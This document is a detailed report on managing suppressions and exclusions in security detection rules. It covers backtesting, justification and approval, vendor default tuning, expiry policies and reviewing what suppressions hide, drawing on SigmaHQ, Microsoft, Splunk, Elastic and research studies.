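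Narrowing an exclusion can be quick. In one revision, a SigmaHQ maintainer changed five exclusions that used bare filenames, including those of the Chrome and Firefox browsers. The maintainer replaced three with full paths and removed the other two, although the process did not require this.

### Backtesting

An analyst can read an exclusion to see what it could match, and backtest it on past data to see what it would have matched. In Google's version of the backtest, the analyst chooses the rules, enters the conditions and selects "Test Exclusion" before switching the exclusion on. The system applies the conditions to the detections those rules produced in the last 30 days and reports how much the exclusion would have reduced their number.

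That number is a poor guide by itself, because the broadest exclusion gives the most impressive fall. A team gets more from the test by reading the alerts behind it:

1. Collect the last 30 days of alerts from the rule.
2. Separate the alerts that the exclusion would remove from those that would remain.
3. Read the removed alerts, or a sample if there are too many. All of them should come from the activity that the exclusion describes, and none should belong to a case that analysts judged to be a real attack.
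4. Look through the remaining alerts for noise that the exclusion misses, such as backups on a third server that nobody mentioned.
5. Repeat the test with a narrower version. If it removes the same harmless alerts, use it instead.

In the month with 500 alerts, the narrowest backup exclusion removes 400. Suppose an exclusion for all of `C:\Program Files\` removes 430. The extra 30 came from other applications, and nobody has shown that they were harmless. A backtest that reports only totals would make the broader exclusion look slightly better.

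Backtests also catch simple mistakes. Every exclusion created through Google's API must contain a query, even when separate filters on the rule's output set the exclusion's limits. In that case, Google suggests a query that matches any machine name. If someone forgets the filters, the exclusion will match every detection from the chosen rules, and the backtest will show a 100 per cent fall in detections.

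A test of an exclusion may not match how the live system behaves. Secureworks calls its preview a guide rather than a guarantee, because the preview searches finished alerts, while a different engine applies suppressions as an alert is still forming. Some information, such as the decoded text of a disguised command, does not exist at that earlier point, so an exclusion that relies on it can match alerts in the preview but suppress nothing in the live system.

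Google's test uses detections that the rules have already produced, which is enough to check a new exclusion on an established rule. To check an exclusion already in force, the team has to rerun the rule over stored logs, because the blocked events never became detections. Panther's *Data Replay (Beta)* describes a way to do this without sending the resulting alerts to anyone, and Datadog's *Historical Jobs* describes one-off searches over a chosen period.

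### Why a clean backtest says little about attacks

If none of the removed alerts was a real attack, the exclusion may still hide the next one. In the network that Yang and colleagues studied, about one alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack. If the same share applied to the 400 alerts that the backup exclusion removes, the chance of finding no such attack among them would be

$$(1-0.0001)^{400}\approx 0.96$$

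The team should therefore expect a clean result even if attacks are as common in the excluded activity as in any other. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one attack, it would need about 30,000 removed alerts, which would take more than six years at 400 a month. The calculation treats alerts as independent, but alerts from one attack tend to arrive together, which makes a month with no attack alerts even more likely.

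Testing an exclusion against past data also relies on analysts' original judgements, so if they wrongly closed a real attack as harmless, the test counts it as noise. The data also predate the exclusion, so they cannot show what an intruder might do after learning of it.

### Recorded attacks and overlapping rules

Teams can test an exclusion against recorded attacks, which an ordinary month of data lacks. Contreras's *TOTAL-REPLAY* describes a tool that feeds Splunk's collection of attack logs into a Splunk system, so a team can test its rules without building a laboratory of machines to attack. The team replays the recordings that should trigger the rule, once without the exclusion and once with it. If an alert disappears when the exclusion is applied, the exclusion covers at least one known attack.

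Replaying recorded attacks works best for testing broad exclusions. The recorded attacks used other people's machines and accounts, so an exclusion that names the company's own file servers cannot match them, and the rule passes even though the exclusion was never tested. A team could replace the names in a copy of the recording with those of an excluded server and account. The backup exclusion should then hide only events that involve `agent.exe`. Replay still covers only attacks that somebody has recorded.

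If an exclusion hides an attack, another rule might still catch it. Before approving the exclusion, the team should check whether any other rule covers the same attack technique. In SigmaHQ, about a quarter of the techniques were covered by only one rule. Dhananjeyan and U suggest that software could make this check using the rules' ATT&CK labels and show the result beside each proposed exclusion.

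The answer depends on the quality of the labels. About 11 per cent of the rules in SigmaHQ's main set are labelled with an attacker's general aim but no technique, so a count by technique leaves them out. Another rule detects failed attempts to open the Windows database of services but is wrongly labelled as detecting the discovery of open application windows. About a third of the rules are labelled only with a broad technique where ATT&CK has more specific versions. Two rules can therefore share a label but detect quite different things, which makes coverage look better than it is. The second rule provides backup only if it can detect the excluded activity, so it must not have the same exclusion.

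### One list for many rules

Shared exception lists are easier to maintain than separate copies of an exclusion. When the company's vulnerability scanner moves to a new address, the team edits one entry, and a reviewer can see every exclusion for the scanner in one place. Sigma's separate filters have the same advantages. Graylog reports that Sigma's creators added them because exclusions inside a public rule cannot account for each organisation's environment, and because attackers may use the excluded paths and behaviour to avoid detection. With a separate filter, the public rule stays general and each company keeps its exceptions private.

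If someone adds `agent.exe` by filename alone to a list that 40 rules use, all 40 will ignore any program with that name. The entry may be reasonable for a shadow-copy rule but wrong for one that detects password theft. It may also remove the backup detection that made the exclusion acceptable.

Elastic shows how many rules are linked to each exception list, so a reviewer can at least see how widely an entry applies. It also requires confirmation before anyone deletes a linked list. But deleting a list brings alerts back, so adding an entry is the more dangerous edit and should get closer review.

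Smaller exclusion lists limit the damage a bad entry can do. Microsoft recommends separate antivirus exclusion lists for different kinds of server, such as web servers and database servers, rather than one shared list. Under the same approach, the vulnerability scanner would have its own list, linked only to the rules it triggers. The team can then backtest a new entry on each linked rule separately, since a combined total could easily hide the one rule on which the entry removes important alerts.

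### When an exclusion is too narrow

A team could narrow the backup exclusion further by adding the program's hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so that the exclusion would no longer cover a different file at the same path. But the next update will change the hash, and the alerts will return. Exclusions that rely on version numbers in folder names or on network addresses also stop matching when those change. Secureworks recommends identifying a machine by its address only if the address is fixed and the machine has no monitoring software to identify it by.

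Automatic tools can make a suppression too narrow. Microsoft, for example, lets an analyst fill in a suppression with all the evidence from an alert and its properties at once. This is quick, but some of those details may never occur together again.

A good reason to err on the side of narrow exclusions is that people notice when one is too narrow, because harmless alerts come back and somebody complains, whereas an overly broad one goes unnoticed. However, the analyst who sees the alerts return will probably add a second exclusion and leave the first in place, because people rarely remove old ones. After a few updates, the rule has several dead entries and one that works, and a reviewer has to work out which is which. Many narrow exclusions can also hide a good deal between them.

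Combining several exclusions into one filter shortens the list but widens what is excluded. Suppose ten servers each run one of five authorised programs. Ten exclusions, one for each server and its program, would be exact. A single filter listing all five programs and all ten servers is much easier to read, but it excludes 50 combinations of program and server, 40 of which the company never uses. That may be sensible if the programs are well protected and an extra combination gives an intruder little.

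A broad exclusion is sometimes correct. If a company runs a program on every machine, an exclusion that lists the machines one by one will be out of date within days and no safer. Dhananjeyan and U point out that even a narrow exclusion can be a mistake.

When a team cannot make an exclusion both narrow and durable, it can use a milder measure. Elastic suggests copying the rule, excluding the authorised activity from the original, and limiting the copy to that activity and giving it a lower risk score. The system still creates the alerts, but they stay out of the urgent queue. For its identity-monitoring product, Microsoft recommends tuning alerts instead of excluding activity, because tuning allows more precise conditions and people can still review the affected alerts. Both approaches leave more to maintain or read than an exclusion does, but a mistake in the conditions does not remove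 the alert altogether.

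## What should justify a suppression, and who should approve it?

A justification should give someone who never saw the alerts enough information to check that the activity was harmless and to tell when the reason no longer holds. Someone other than the proposer should approve the suppression, and the more detection it gives up, the more senior the approver should be. Many suppressions have neither a justification nor an independent approver, because they come with public rules or a vendor's default settings and nobody in the organisation decides on them.

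### What a justification contains

The company with the noisy backup program might justify its exclusion like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which alerts prompted it? | 400 of the shadow-copy rule's 500 alerts last month, with links to them |
| What shows that the activity is harmless? | The alert times match the backup system's own job log, and `agent.exe` carries the vendor's valid signature |
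| Who owns the activity? | The backup administrator, who confirmed the job by telephone |
| What will the rule now miss? | Any misuse of `agent.exe` on the two file servers under `svc-backup` |
| What else would catch that? | A rule that alerts when any program deletes shadow copies, with no exclusion for `agent.exe` |
| When does the reason lapse? | When the company replaces the backup program, moves the job or retires the account |

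A weak version would be "authorised backup software". That may be true, but a reviewer would have to repeat the investigation to find out.

Evidence that the activity is harmless has to come from outside the alerts, because they could look the same if an intruder took over `agent.exe`. Repetition proves little, since malware can also run every night. The job log and the administrator's answer are better evidence because they don't depend on the analyst's reading of the alert.

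The lapse condition can include details that would make the exclusion break too easily if they were part of it. In Practical 365, Thijs Lecomte, who leads a security operations team, describes a nightly backup of the ServiceNow ticketing system that kept raising incidents. He advised leaving the software's version out of the exclusion, because the next upgrade would have broken the exclusion. But an upgrade might also change how the backup works and end the need for the exclusion. If the team records the version in the justification, the exclusion still works after an upgrade, and a reviewer can see that the original reason for it may no longer apply.

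*Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* contains a typical weak suppression entry. It excludes a finance service account in the early morning, and the reason given is "Scheduled finance reporting". The entry doesn't name the reporting program or anyone who could confirm that the reports still run. The exclusion is also broader than the reason justifies, because it covers anything the account does during those hours that the rule would otherwise detect.

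The same workflow asks for the false-positive pattern, the business justification, the expected impact and a review date. But its change requests describe impact only as a fall in false positives, so proposers have no reason to mention what the rule will miss.

### What SigmaHQ's maintainers wrote

SigmaHQ's maintainers often gave a reason for a suppression, but seldom a full one. Dhananjeyan and U searched the subject lines of commits (saved changes to the repository) for words such as "false positive", "noisy", "benign" and "legitimate". They matched 1,203 of the 1,642 suppressions to a single commit on the same day. Of those commits, 30.9 per cent used these words, compared with 3.0 per cent of 4,528 other revisions. Words that only describe the edit, such as "filter" or "exclude", appeared in 10.8 per cent of the suppression commits.

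False alarms prompted at least 30.9 per cent of the suppressions. The share may be higher, because most subject lines are terse and a maintainer may put the reason elsewhere. Roth, for example, explained the Defender upgrades in a comment inside the rule. Dhananjeyan and U therefore rely on the tenfold difference between the two groups and make no claim about what prompted the other 69 per cent.

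However, the figure overstates how often suppressions are well justified, because a search for reason-language cannot distinguish a full explanation from a partial one. For example, when Roth excluded `taskhostw.exe` from the rule about access to login credentials, the message was "fix: FPs noticed with Aurora" (Aurora is a program that runs Sigma rules). A later reader can learn from this where the alerts came from, but not what `taskhostw.exe` was doing or why it was safe to ignore.

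### Silencing a warning that was right

People also silence warnings that are correct. The evidence comes from software development, where programmers use static-analysis tools to check source code for likely bugs without running it. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) examined 1,425 open-source Java projects that used the tools FindBugs or SpotBugs. Only about one in six had any suppressions. Of these, 168 kept them in configuration files and 91 in annotations beside the code, including 20 that did both.

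Two of the researchers read samples of 368 configuration entries and 340 annotations, together with the code they covered, and worked out the likely reason for each:

| Why the developer silenced the warning | Configuration files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| The tool was wrong | 5% | 4% |
| The code matched the warning but needed no change | 68% | 61% |
| The problem was real and the developer left it unfixed | 27% | 34% |

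Liargkovas and colleagues count only the first row as false positives. The second row resembles benign triggers in security monitoring and includes warnings about test code, where many of the usual standards do not apply. Under the broader definition that suits alert queues, false positives would be the majority.

The last row matters most for security teams. Suppose the team suppresses the alert about an old system's outdated Java. The alert was correct and the weakness is still there, so "false positive" is the wrong justification. The organisation has decided to live with a risk. The form should record that decision, and someone with authority to accept the risk should sign it.

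The proportions probably differ in a security operations centre, because developers can fix their own code, whereas analysts usually depend on another department to replace an old system. The two researchers also inferred the reasons from the code, although they initially agreed on 84 per cent of the configuration entries and 91 per cent of the annotations.

### Keeping the form from filling with boilerplate

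If a form asks for a reason, people in a hurry will type "known good". An entry like "scheduled finance reporting" would also fill the field. Making the field longer or compulsory would not help, because nobody can check phrases like these.

It helps to ask for answers that a reviewer or a program can verify. The proposer should link to actual alerts, so the reviewer can open a few and compare them with the exclusion. The owner should be a named person who has confirmed the activity. Software can fill in the backtest result and the list of overlapping rules. The proposer then writes only what needs judgement, mainly why the activity is harmless and when that might change.

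The form also has to be less trouble than the alternatives. Vermeer and colleagues found that teams often switch off noisy commercial rules. If a narrow exclusion requires six answers and a second signature while anyone can disable the whole rule with one click, the form will reduce coverage. Disabling a rule should therefore require at least as much justification as excluding one program from it.

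### Why a second person should approve

The person proposing a suppression is often the one dealing with the noisy alerts, and has already decided that the activity is harmless. A colleague is more likely to notice if the suppression covers more activity than the evidence justifies. Requiring someone else's approval also protects against a dishonest analyst, or an intruder using an analyst's account, who could otherwise silence alerts about their own activity.

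The owner of the activity should supply evidence but should not approve the suppression. A backup administrator knows whether the backup job is genuine, but may not know what else the rule detects and would be happy to stop getting calls about it. Someone in security has to judge what detection would be lost and whether that is acceptable.

Lecomte recommends that at least one other person approve every exclusion, and that the team enforce this with software that installs changes only after approval. In detection as code, the proposer edits a copy of the rule file and requests to merge it into the main version. Automatic tests run on the request, and another person reads the change before merging it. The monitoring system then receives the new rule.

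*Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* shows why a person still has to read the change. In its main example, the analyst's comment asks for the rule to exclude events where the machine's name is *not* the one given, which, taken literally, would silence every machine except the one with the authorised software. The agent instead writes a sensible exclusion for only that machine, and the request includes the analyst's comment as its justification. A reviewer who compares the comment with the change will see that they don't match and can ask the analyst what was meant.

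Under the workflow's checklist, reviewers should reject exclusions for entire subnets, but one of its own examples excludes a development network with 65,536 addresses, and the automatic tests might not catch this. The sample deployment script installs any change that reaches the main version and passes the tests, without requiring approval. The team has to configure the repository separately to require a colleague's approval before a change reaches the main version.

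Such a process covers only the suppressions that go through it. When Lecomte wrote, outside software could not create alert-tuning rules in Microsoft's Defender XDR console or exclusions in its identity-monitoring product. Lecomte preferred to put the exclusions in Sentinel, which software could manage. Defender would still create each incident, and Sentinel would then have to close it. This gave the team an approval step and a record, but it distorted incident statistics and added work. Lecomte considers the approach worthwhile for a mature team but too complex for some organisations.

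### More approval for more risk

If every suppression needs three signatures, people will stop proposing narrow ones or stop reading them. The workflow has a detection engineer check the technical change and the head of the operations centre check its practical effect, while a security architect approves "high-risk" changes. It doesn't define high risk, but a team could do so with properties that it can mostly read from the rules:

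| Proposed suppression | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| One program on named machines, with another rule covering the same activity | A second detection engineer |
| A directory tree, a large group of machines or an entry in a shared exception list | A second engineer and the head of the operations centre |
| Any exclusion on a rule with sole coverage, or one that an intruder without special rights could satisfy across many machines | The same two people and a security architect |
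| A correct alert about a weakness that the organisation will not fix | The same three people and whoever is accountable for the affected system |

This grading concentrates effort where a mistake would do the most harm. Dhananjeyan and U similarly suggest that proposers should have to justify broad exclusions that need no special rights before anyone merges them. However, the grading depends on coverage labels that are often wrong, so an engineer who thinks a proposal belongs in a higher row should be able to move it there.

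When a rule floods the queue at night and the analyst on duty cannot wait for a second person, the analyst should be able to apply an emergency suppression alone, provided it expires automatically within a day. If throttling is enough, it is the best choice. On the next working day, a second person decides whether to approve a lasting change, and if no change is approved, the alerts return. The reviewer should also ask what caused the flood, since an intruder could create one deliberately to get the rule suppressed.

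### What the formal standards require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is the catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies, and many companies use it too. Its control on changes, CM-3 (reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*), requires an organisation to decide which types of change to control, then approve or reject each proposal after considering its effect on security. The organisation must also document its decisions and keep records of the changes.

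CM-3 does not mention detection suppressions, so it applies to them only by interpretation. Each organisation decides which types of change to control. One that lists server settings but omits detection exclusions could follow its procedure and never review an exclusion.

Related controls also apply to suppressions, though they don't mention them specifically. CM-4 covers analysing the impact of changes, and the guidance reproduced by Open Security Architecture includes assessing how a change might affect existing controls. A detection rule is one of those controls, and an exclusion weakens it. CM-5, in STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change*, limits changes to qualified and authorised people, which for suppressions would mean restricting who can edit exclusions in the product's console. AC-5 covers separation of duties, but again each organisation chooses which duties to separate.

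An optional addition to CM-3 resembles detection as code. Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control* gives the older wording, in which software notifies the approvers, highlights late approvals and blocks the change until all necessary approvals are in.

Under item ID.RA-07 of NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework, quoted in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, organisations manage "changes and exceptions", assess their risk, and record and track them. The item is easy to apply to Elastic's exclusions, which Elastic calls exceptions, but it covers exceptions of every kind and isn't specific to detection suppressions. An organisation can avoid disputes with its auditors over whether the item applies by naming detection suppressions in its own change policy.

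### Exclusions that arrive with public rules

A maintainer who adds an exclusion to a public rule may have a good reason, but cannot know who owns the excluded activity in each organisation that installs the rule, or which other rules that organisation runs. Dhananjeyan and U believe that few users read the changes they import, although they did not measure this.

Reading the changes is feasible. SigmaHQ's maintainers added exclusions three to four times a week on average, though the rate rose to about 60 a month in the busiest period, between October 2021 and January 2023. Before each import, a program could list every new exclusion and every value added to an old one. The reviewer would first check whether the organisation runs the software in question. If it doesn't, the team doesn't need the exclusion and can leave it out. Otherwise, the exclusion should get the same justification and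 approval as a local one.

A team that leaves out an exclusion has to maintain a local version of the rule, and a careless update will put the exclusion back. Keeping rules under version control lets the team spot this by comparing the new public version with its own, but a team that receives rules automatically through a commercial product may not be able to make that comparison.

### Suppressions that Microsoft switches on

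In 2026 Microsoft began suppressing some alerts in Defender XDR by default, without requiring customers' approval. Customers could opt out beforehand or switch off individual rules later.

| Alerts affected | Date of notice | Start date in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 types of email-security alert | 28 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
| Endpoint alerts covered by six rules | 6 February 2026 | 18 February 2026 |
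| Data-loss alerts | 1 September 2026 | 12 October 2026 |

Microsoft announced the email rules first, in *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues* (2026). Administrators could see the rules and switch them off from 25 January, but customers who learned of them from the notice had only eight days before they took effect. On 20 February, Microsoft issued another notice about the same 12 rules with a start date of 3 March, so some customers may have received the rules later. Microsoft (2026) gave slightly more warning of the endpoint rules, which concern alerts from computers and servers.

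These exact dates come from copies of Microsoft's notices to customers. Microsoft's public pages confirm the general sequence. The February edition of *Monthly news* (2026) lists the built-in rules as a public preview, and *What's new* lists them as generally available in April for both email and endpoint alerts.

The email and endpoint rules apply to informational and low-severity alerts. For some types of email alert, Defender investigates automatically and reopens the alert if a person needs to look at it. Adversary Lab (2026), in the security newsletter *Microsoft is auto-closing your alerts*, welcomes this for employees' reports of spam but has reservations about some of the other types. The 12 types include alerts that Defender has removed an email containing a malicious file after delivery. Even if the removal worked, the email was in somebody's inbox first, and a team might want to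 know whether that person opened the file.

Some endpoint rules go further than closing the alert and turn it into a "behavior", a record that analysts can search for but that creates no incident and never appears among the open alerts. Microsoft (2026) planned the same treatment for alerts from its data-loss prevention service, which flags confidential information that may be leaving the organisation. The notice sets no severity limit. The alerts remain visible in a separate Microsoft portal, but Microsoft also warns that software which collects them through the usual interface will have to get them another way. A company that feeds them into its own ticketing system could therefore stop receiving tickets without having changed anything.

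Vendors can also narrow what customers see without a tuning rule. Microsoft's *Upcoming Changes to Entra Identity Protection Alert Settings in Defender XDR* announced that Defender would by default take in only high-severity alerts about user identities, instead of all of them. Customers could change the setting back after the December 2025 update.

Microsoft sees alerts from far more networks than any customer does and may well be right that most of these are noise, but it cannot know whether a particular company relies on one of them. The three notices about tuning rules cover 19 rules, few enough for the head of an operations centre to review one by one, switch off the unsuitable ones and record a reason for keeping the rest. Providers that run security for several organisations need to take more care, because copying one configuration to all of them makes the decision for clients who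 never saw the notice. Microsoft plans to add more rules, and because there can be as few as eight days between notice and activation, someone has to read its announcements every week.

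## When should a suppression expire, and how can it be reviewed while it is silent?

A suppression should expire when the reason for it ends, or after a fixed term if nobody knows when that will be. Until then, a team can check whether the suppression is still right by reviewing the matches it hides, but only if the monitoring system records them. Some products do, while others discard the matches without creating an alert.

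### Expiry by date, by event and by disuse

The simplest kind of expiry is a fixed date, such as 90 days for the company's backup exclusion. A date is easy to automate, but it is a guess at how long the exclusion will be needed. The backup program will probably still be running on day 91, or the company may have replaced it on day 20.

Ending a suppression on an event can fit the reason for it better than ending it on a fixed date. If a team suppresses alerts about mass file copying while the company moves to a new storage system, the suppression should end when the move does. But someone has to record in the monitoring system that the move is over.

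Expel's *Suppression Rules* describes a suppression that expires automatically. Expel monitors other companies' systems, and when a customer connects a new security device, Expel suppresses the device's alerts while it tunes them to reduce noise. This tuning lasts about two days or until the customer's contract starts, whichever is later. The suppression then lifts and full monitoring begins.

Often people have to remove a suppression by hand. Marie Curie, a British charity, has a rule in Microsoft Sentinel that raises an incident when firewall logs stop arriving. Planned work on a firewall can trigger the rule, so the security team adds that firewall to an exception list just before the work and removes it as soon as possible afterwards. Calendar invitations remind the team of both steps. If everyone overlooks the second invitation, the exception stays in place. A team can guard against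 that by also giving the exception an expiry date shortly after the planned end of the work.

Expiry by disuse ends a suppression that has matched nothing for a set period. Evidence from software development suggests that such suppressions are common and sometimes harmful. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the comments that programmers put in Python code to silence warnings from the static-analysis tool Pylint. In ten projects, 952 of the 1,873 suppressions (50.8 per cent) hid no warning. Ninety-nine of them named a warning that Pylint's developers had since renamed.

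Hu and colleagues found 59 cases, among 1,537 suppression histories, in which a suppression later hid warnings that probably nobody had considered. One comment at the top of a file hid three warnings at first and 56 more later, all about a different part of the code. Six of the 59 suppressions had been hiding nothing until a change elsewhere in the code produced a new warning that they matched. Similarly, an exclusion for a program the company has removed matches nothing until an intruder gives a file the same name.

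But it is harder to tell from security logs whether a suppression is unused. Pylint checks a whole program in one pass, so the researchers could tell whether a suppression was hiding anything at that moment. Logs show only what happened during the period examined. AlgoSec, which sells software for managing firewalls, describes the same problem with firewall rules, which allow or block network traffic. A rule may look unused because its traffic occurs only at the end of each quarter, or because an upgrade reset the counter. AlgoSec concludes that no period of 30, 60 or 90 days is safe for every rule.

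If a suppression expires after a period of disuse, that period should cover the longest cycle in the activity the suppression describes. A suppression for a year-end accounting job needs more than a year. Expiry based on disuse also does not catch the more dangerous cases, because a suppression that hides an active intruder is in constant use. It works best alongside an expiry date, to remove unused suppressions early.

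### What should happen at expiry

Some weeks before a suppression expires, software should send its owner the original justification and a summary of what the suppression has hidden since the last approval. The owner can then narrow the suppression, apply to renew it or let it lapse. If nobody responds, the suppression should expire and the alerts should return.

Renewing a suppression should require fresh evidence. The original justification for the backup exclusion showed only that `agent.exe` was running backups in March, not that it still was in June. The owner should supply a recent job log and a new confirmation from the backup administrator, and someone else should approve the renewal as they would a new suppression.

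A question on Splunk's user forum shows what can happen without that preparation. GenericSplunkUs, in *Splunk Enterprise Security*, reported a batch of new alerts, apparently caused by earlier suppressions expiring. The user wanted to verify that the alerts were false positives before suppressing them again, but the suppression page listed only current suppressions, and the user could not find a history of what the old ones had hidden. Teams should therefore keep expired suppressions on file with their justifications. Elastic at least lets teams include expired exceptions when they export a list.

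When alerts return, they can also trigger automated responses, which Secureworks, for example, holds back during a suppression. If the shadow-copy rule is set to isolate any machine that triggers it, a missed renewal could take a file server offline during the nightly backup. The warning to the owner should list any automated responses attached to the rule, and the team should switch them off or require a person's approval before the suppression expires.

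Teams should also test that expiry works as they expect, because two Splunk manuals describe it differently. According to *Notable Event Suppressions*, from an older manual, the system disables a suppression once it reaches its time limit. The version 8.0 manual says the suppression stays on after that time. Later alerts appear normally, but alerts from the original period stay hidden until somebody turns the suppression off. An investigator searching in May for alerts hidden by a suppression that expired in March could therefore still find none.

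A team can easily test whether a suppression expires properly. It creates a harmless event that triggers a rule, suppresses that event for an hour, and repeats it after the hour is up. The second event should raise an alert. The team should then search for the first event to check whether the expired suppression still hides it.

### What current products offer

Products differ most in what happens if the person creating a suppression doesn't set an expiry. Elastic's exceptions have an optional expiry date and time, so an exception without one stays in force. Datadog's *Suppressions* describes a similar optional date.

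Splunk lets a team exclude a rule's findings from risk scores until a set date or indefinitely. For exclusions that match a particular field, Splunk's *Create a finding exclusion rule using UEBA configuration page* tells the user to enter an end date or tick a box marked "No end date". This is slightly better than an optional end date, because the user has to choose to make the exclusion permanent. The user also selects one of three reasons: "Remediated", "Accepted" or "Detection accuracy". A team could give each reason its own maximum term. An exclusion for a badly written rule, for instance, needs to last only until someone corrects the rule.

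When an analyst creates an automation rule from an incident, Microsoft Sentinel fills in a 24-hour expiry, which Microsoft says reduces the chance of missing a real attack. The alternative is to edit the detection rule's query. Microsoft describes this as suitable for permanent exceptions, and it usually requires an engineer.

Google's exclusions last until somebody disables them, unless the team uses the timestamp workaround. Its playbooks (automated response procedures) can suppress duplicate alerts about a given network address or machine until a set time.

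Sumo Logic's *About Signal Suppression* describes lists of addresses, machine names and other indicators that stop a match from contributing to an alert. A team can give each indicator a time to live, after which its suppression ends.

| Measure | When it ends | What a reviewer can find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic exception | On an optional date | No alert |
| Datadog suppression | On an optional date | No alert |
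| Google exclusion | When someone disables it | No alert |
| Google playbook suppression | At a set time | A record in the case details |
| Splunk suppression | At its expiration time, for new alerts | The hidden alert |
| Sentinel automation rule | After 24 hours, unless the analyst changes this | A closed incident with the reason |
| Sumo Logic indicator | After an optional time to live | The match, marked as suppressed |

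### How quickly suppressions accumulate

Expiry limits how many suppressions are in force at once. In the long run, that number depends on how fast people add suppressions and how long each one lasts:

$$\text{number in force}=\text{additions per month}\times\text{average lifetime in months}$$

This is Little's law, a standard result from the study of queues. It also gives the number of people in a shop from their arrival rate and the time they stay.

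Suppose a team adds 20 suppressions a month and they last as long as the exclusions in SigmaHQ. Dhananjeyan and U estimate that an exclusion there is in force for an average of 978 of its first 1,095 days. After three years the team will have added 720 suppressions, and the number in force will be

$$720\times\frac{978}{1095}\approx 643$$

About 87 per cent of exclusions survive three years, so the total is still growing by roughly 17 a month at that point.

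Now suppose that every suppression has a 90-day term and the team renews half of those that reach the end of a term. The 50 per cent renewal rate is an assumption, and no measurement supports it. Half of the suppressions last one term, a quarter last two, an eighth last three, and so on, for an average life of 180 days:

$$\frac{90}{1-0.5}=180\text{ days}\approx 5.9\text{ months},\qquad 20\times 5.9\approx 118\text{ in force}$$

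Each suppression comes up for a decision twice on average, so the team makes 40 expiry decisions a month. At ten minutes each, that is less than seven hours' work.

The result depends heavily on the renewal rate. With the same 20 additions a month and 90-day terms, the long-run figures are:

| Share renewed each time | Average lifetime | Number in force | Decisions per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 120 days | 79 | 27 |
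| 50% | 180 days | 118 | 40 |
| 80% | 450 days | 296 | 100 |
| 90% | 900 days | 592 | 200 |

At a 90 per cent renewal rate, the team does five times as much work as at 50 per cent and ends up with five times as many suppressions. Many exclusions describe permanent features of common software, so high renewal rates are quite likely if every suppression has the same short term.

A longer term reduces the work because more reasons lapse before anyone has to decide. If reasons end at a steady rate and half remain after 90 days, a quarter will remain after 180. With 180-day terms, the team would then make 27 decisions a month instead of 40, while the number of suppressions in force would rise from 118 to 158. But a suppression could stay in force for up to six months after its reason has ended.

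A suppression's term should therefore depend on its reason. A suppression for maintenance needs hours or days. For a new exclusion whose reason might change, 90 days is a reasonable first term, since the person who wrote it will probably still remember the reason. In SigmaHQ, most removals came within the first year. If the reason still holds after one or two renewals, the team could extend the term to a year.

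### Keeping a record of what a suppression hides

Reviewers can search for alerts that the system created and then hid or closed. When an exclusion prevents an alert from being created, they have only the source logs, where the relevant records look like any others.

Splunk can quieten a rule by suppression or throttling, but only suppression keeps the silenced alerts for review. Suppressed alerts still go into the index of alerts and count towards totals on some dashboards. A setting, off by default, adds them to two more dashboards so that managers can check whether the team has overlooked any. With throttling, Splunk never creates the repeat alerts.

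Secureworks makes review easier still by letting an analyst open a suppression and search for every alert it has suppressed. The page also shows the number of matches, the date of the last one and a graph, but only if the suppression has matched something in the past seven days. Otherwise, the reviewer has to run the search to find out whether it has been idle for eight days or a year. Sumo Logic can record why it suppressed a match, for instance by naming the block of network addresses responsible.

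With an early-acting exclusion, a team can create the missing record itself by running a copy of the rule that matches only the excluded activity. In Sigma, the two versions need different condition lines:

```yaml
# The rule that raises alerts
condition: selection and not filter_backup

# The copy that records what the exclusion hides
condition: selection and filter_backup
```

A copy of the rule can record what an exclusion hides by writing its matches to a separate log without raising alerts. This roughly doubles the resources needed to run the rule, and the filter must stay identical in both versions, or the copy will record something other than what the exclusion hides. For most exclusions this is probably too much trouble, but it makes more sense for a broad exclusion or one on a rule that provides the only coverage of a threat.

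The system needs to keep hidden matches for at least the suppression's full term, plus time for the reviewer to read them. If a suppression lasts 90 days but the system deletes matches after 30, two thirds of the evidence will be gone when the owner applies for renewal.

### Counting, sampling and trial removal

The easiest way to review a suppression is to count the matches it hides. The backup exclusion hides about 400 matches a month, or 13 a night. If the number doubles, something has changed, perhaps only the backup schedule. If it falls to zero, the company may have retired the program, or its logs may have stopped arriving.

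The details of the matches are often more informative than the count. The backup exclusion names a program, two servers and an account, so those can't vary among its matches. A reviewer should look at what can vary, such as the time of day or the program that started `agent.exe`. If a scheduling service normally starts the backup at 2 a.m., a match at 3 p.m. that began with someone typing a command is worth checking. With a broader exclusion, the reviewer can also look for new machines, accounts and programs. An exclusion for a whole directory tree could hide the same number of matches every month even if the programs responsible changed completely.

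Software can check for such changes every day and alert an analyst when it finds one. The alert has to be rare, or the team will soon want to suppress it too. A new combination of program and machine is a better trigger than a modest rise in the count.

Neither check will catch an intruder who behaves like the backup program, so someone should also read a sample of the matches. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how Expel samples its analysts' decisions with a method that factories use to inspect batches of goods. Expel reviews 20 of about 500 alerts a day. This is the lightest level of inspection and assumes that quality is already good. Peters and Hencinski advise moving to a stricter level if the sample shows otherwise. A team could similarly take larger samples from new or recently widened suppressions.

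A random sample of 20 can easily miss rare problems, though it usually finds common ones. Suppose 40 of the 400 hidden matches came from something other than the backup job. The sample would include at least one of them about 88 per cent of the time. If only one match came from an intruder, the chance of including it would be 5 per cent. Reading one match from each distinct combination of starting program and hour is likely to work better, because an intruder's match has a fair chance of being the only one with its combination.

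A team can also lift the suppression for a trial period. The backup program raises about 150 alerts a month on the quieter of the two servers, so removing only that server from the exclusion for a week would bring back about 35. An analyst can compare these alerts with the backup system's job log. If they all match, the team has the fresh evidence it needs to renew the suppression.

Trial removal is most useful where the product doesn't keep hidden matches, because otherwise the analyst can read the same 35 matches without disturbing anyone. It has the same weakness as expiry by disuse, since a week without matches doesn't rule out a job that runs once a quarter.

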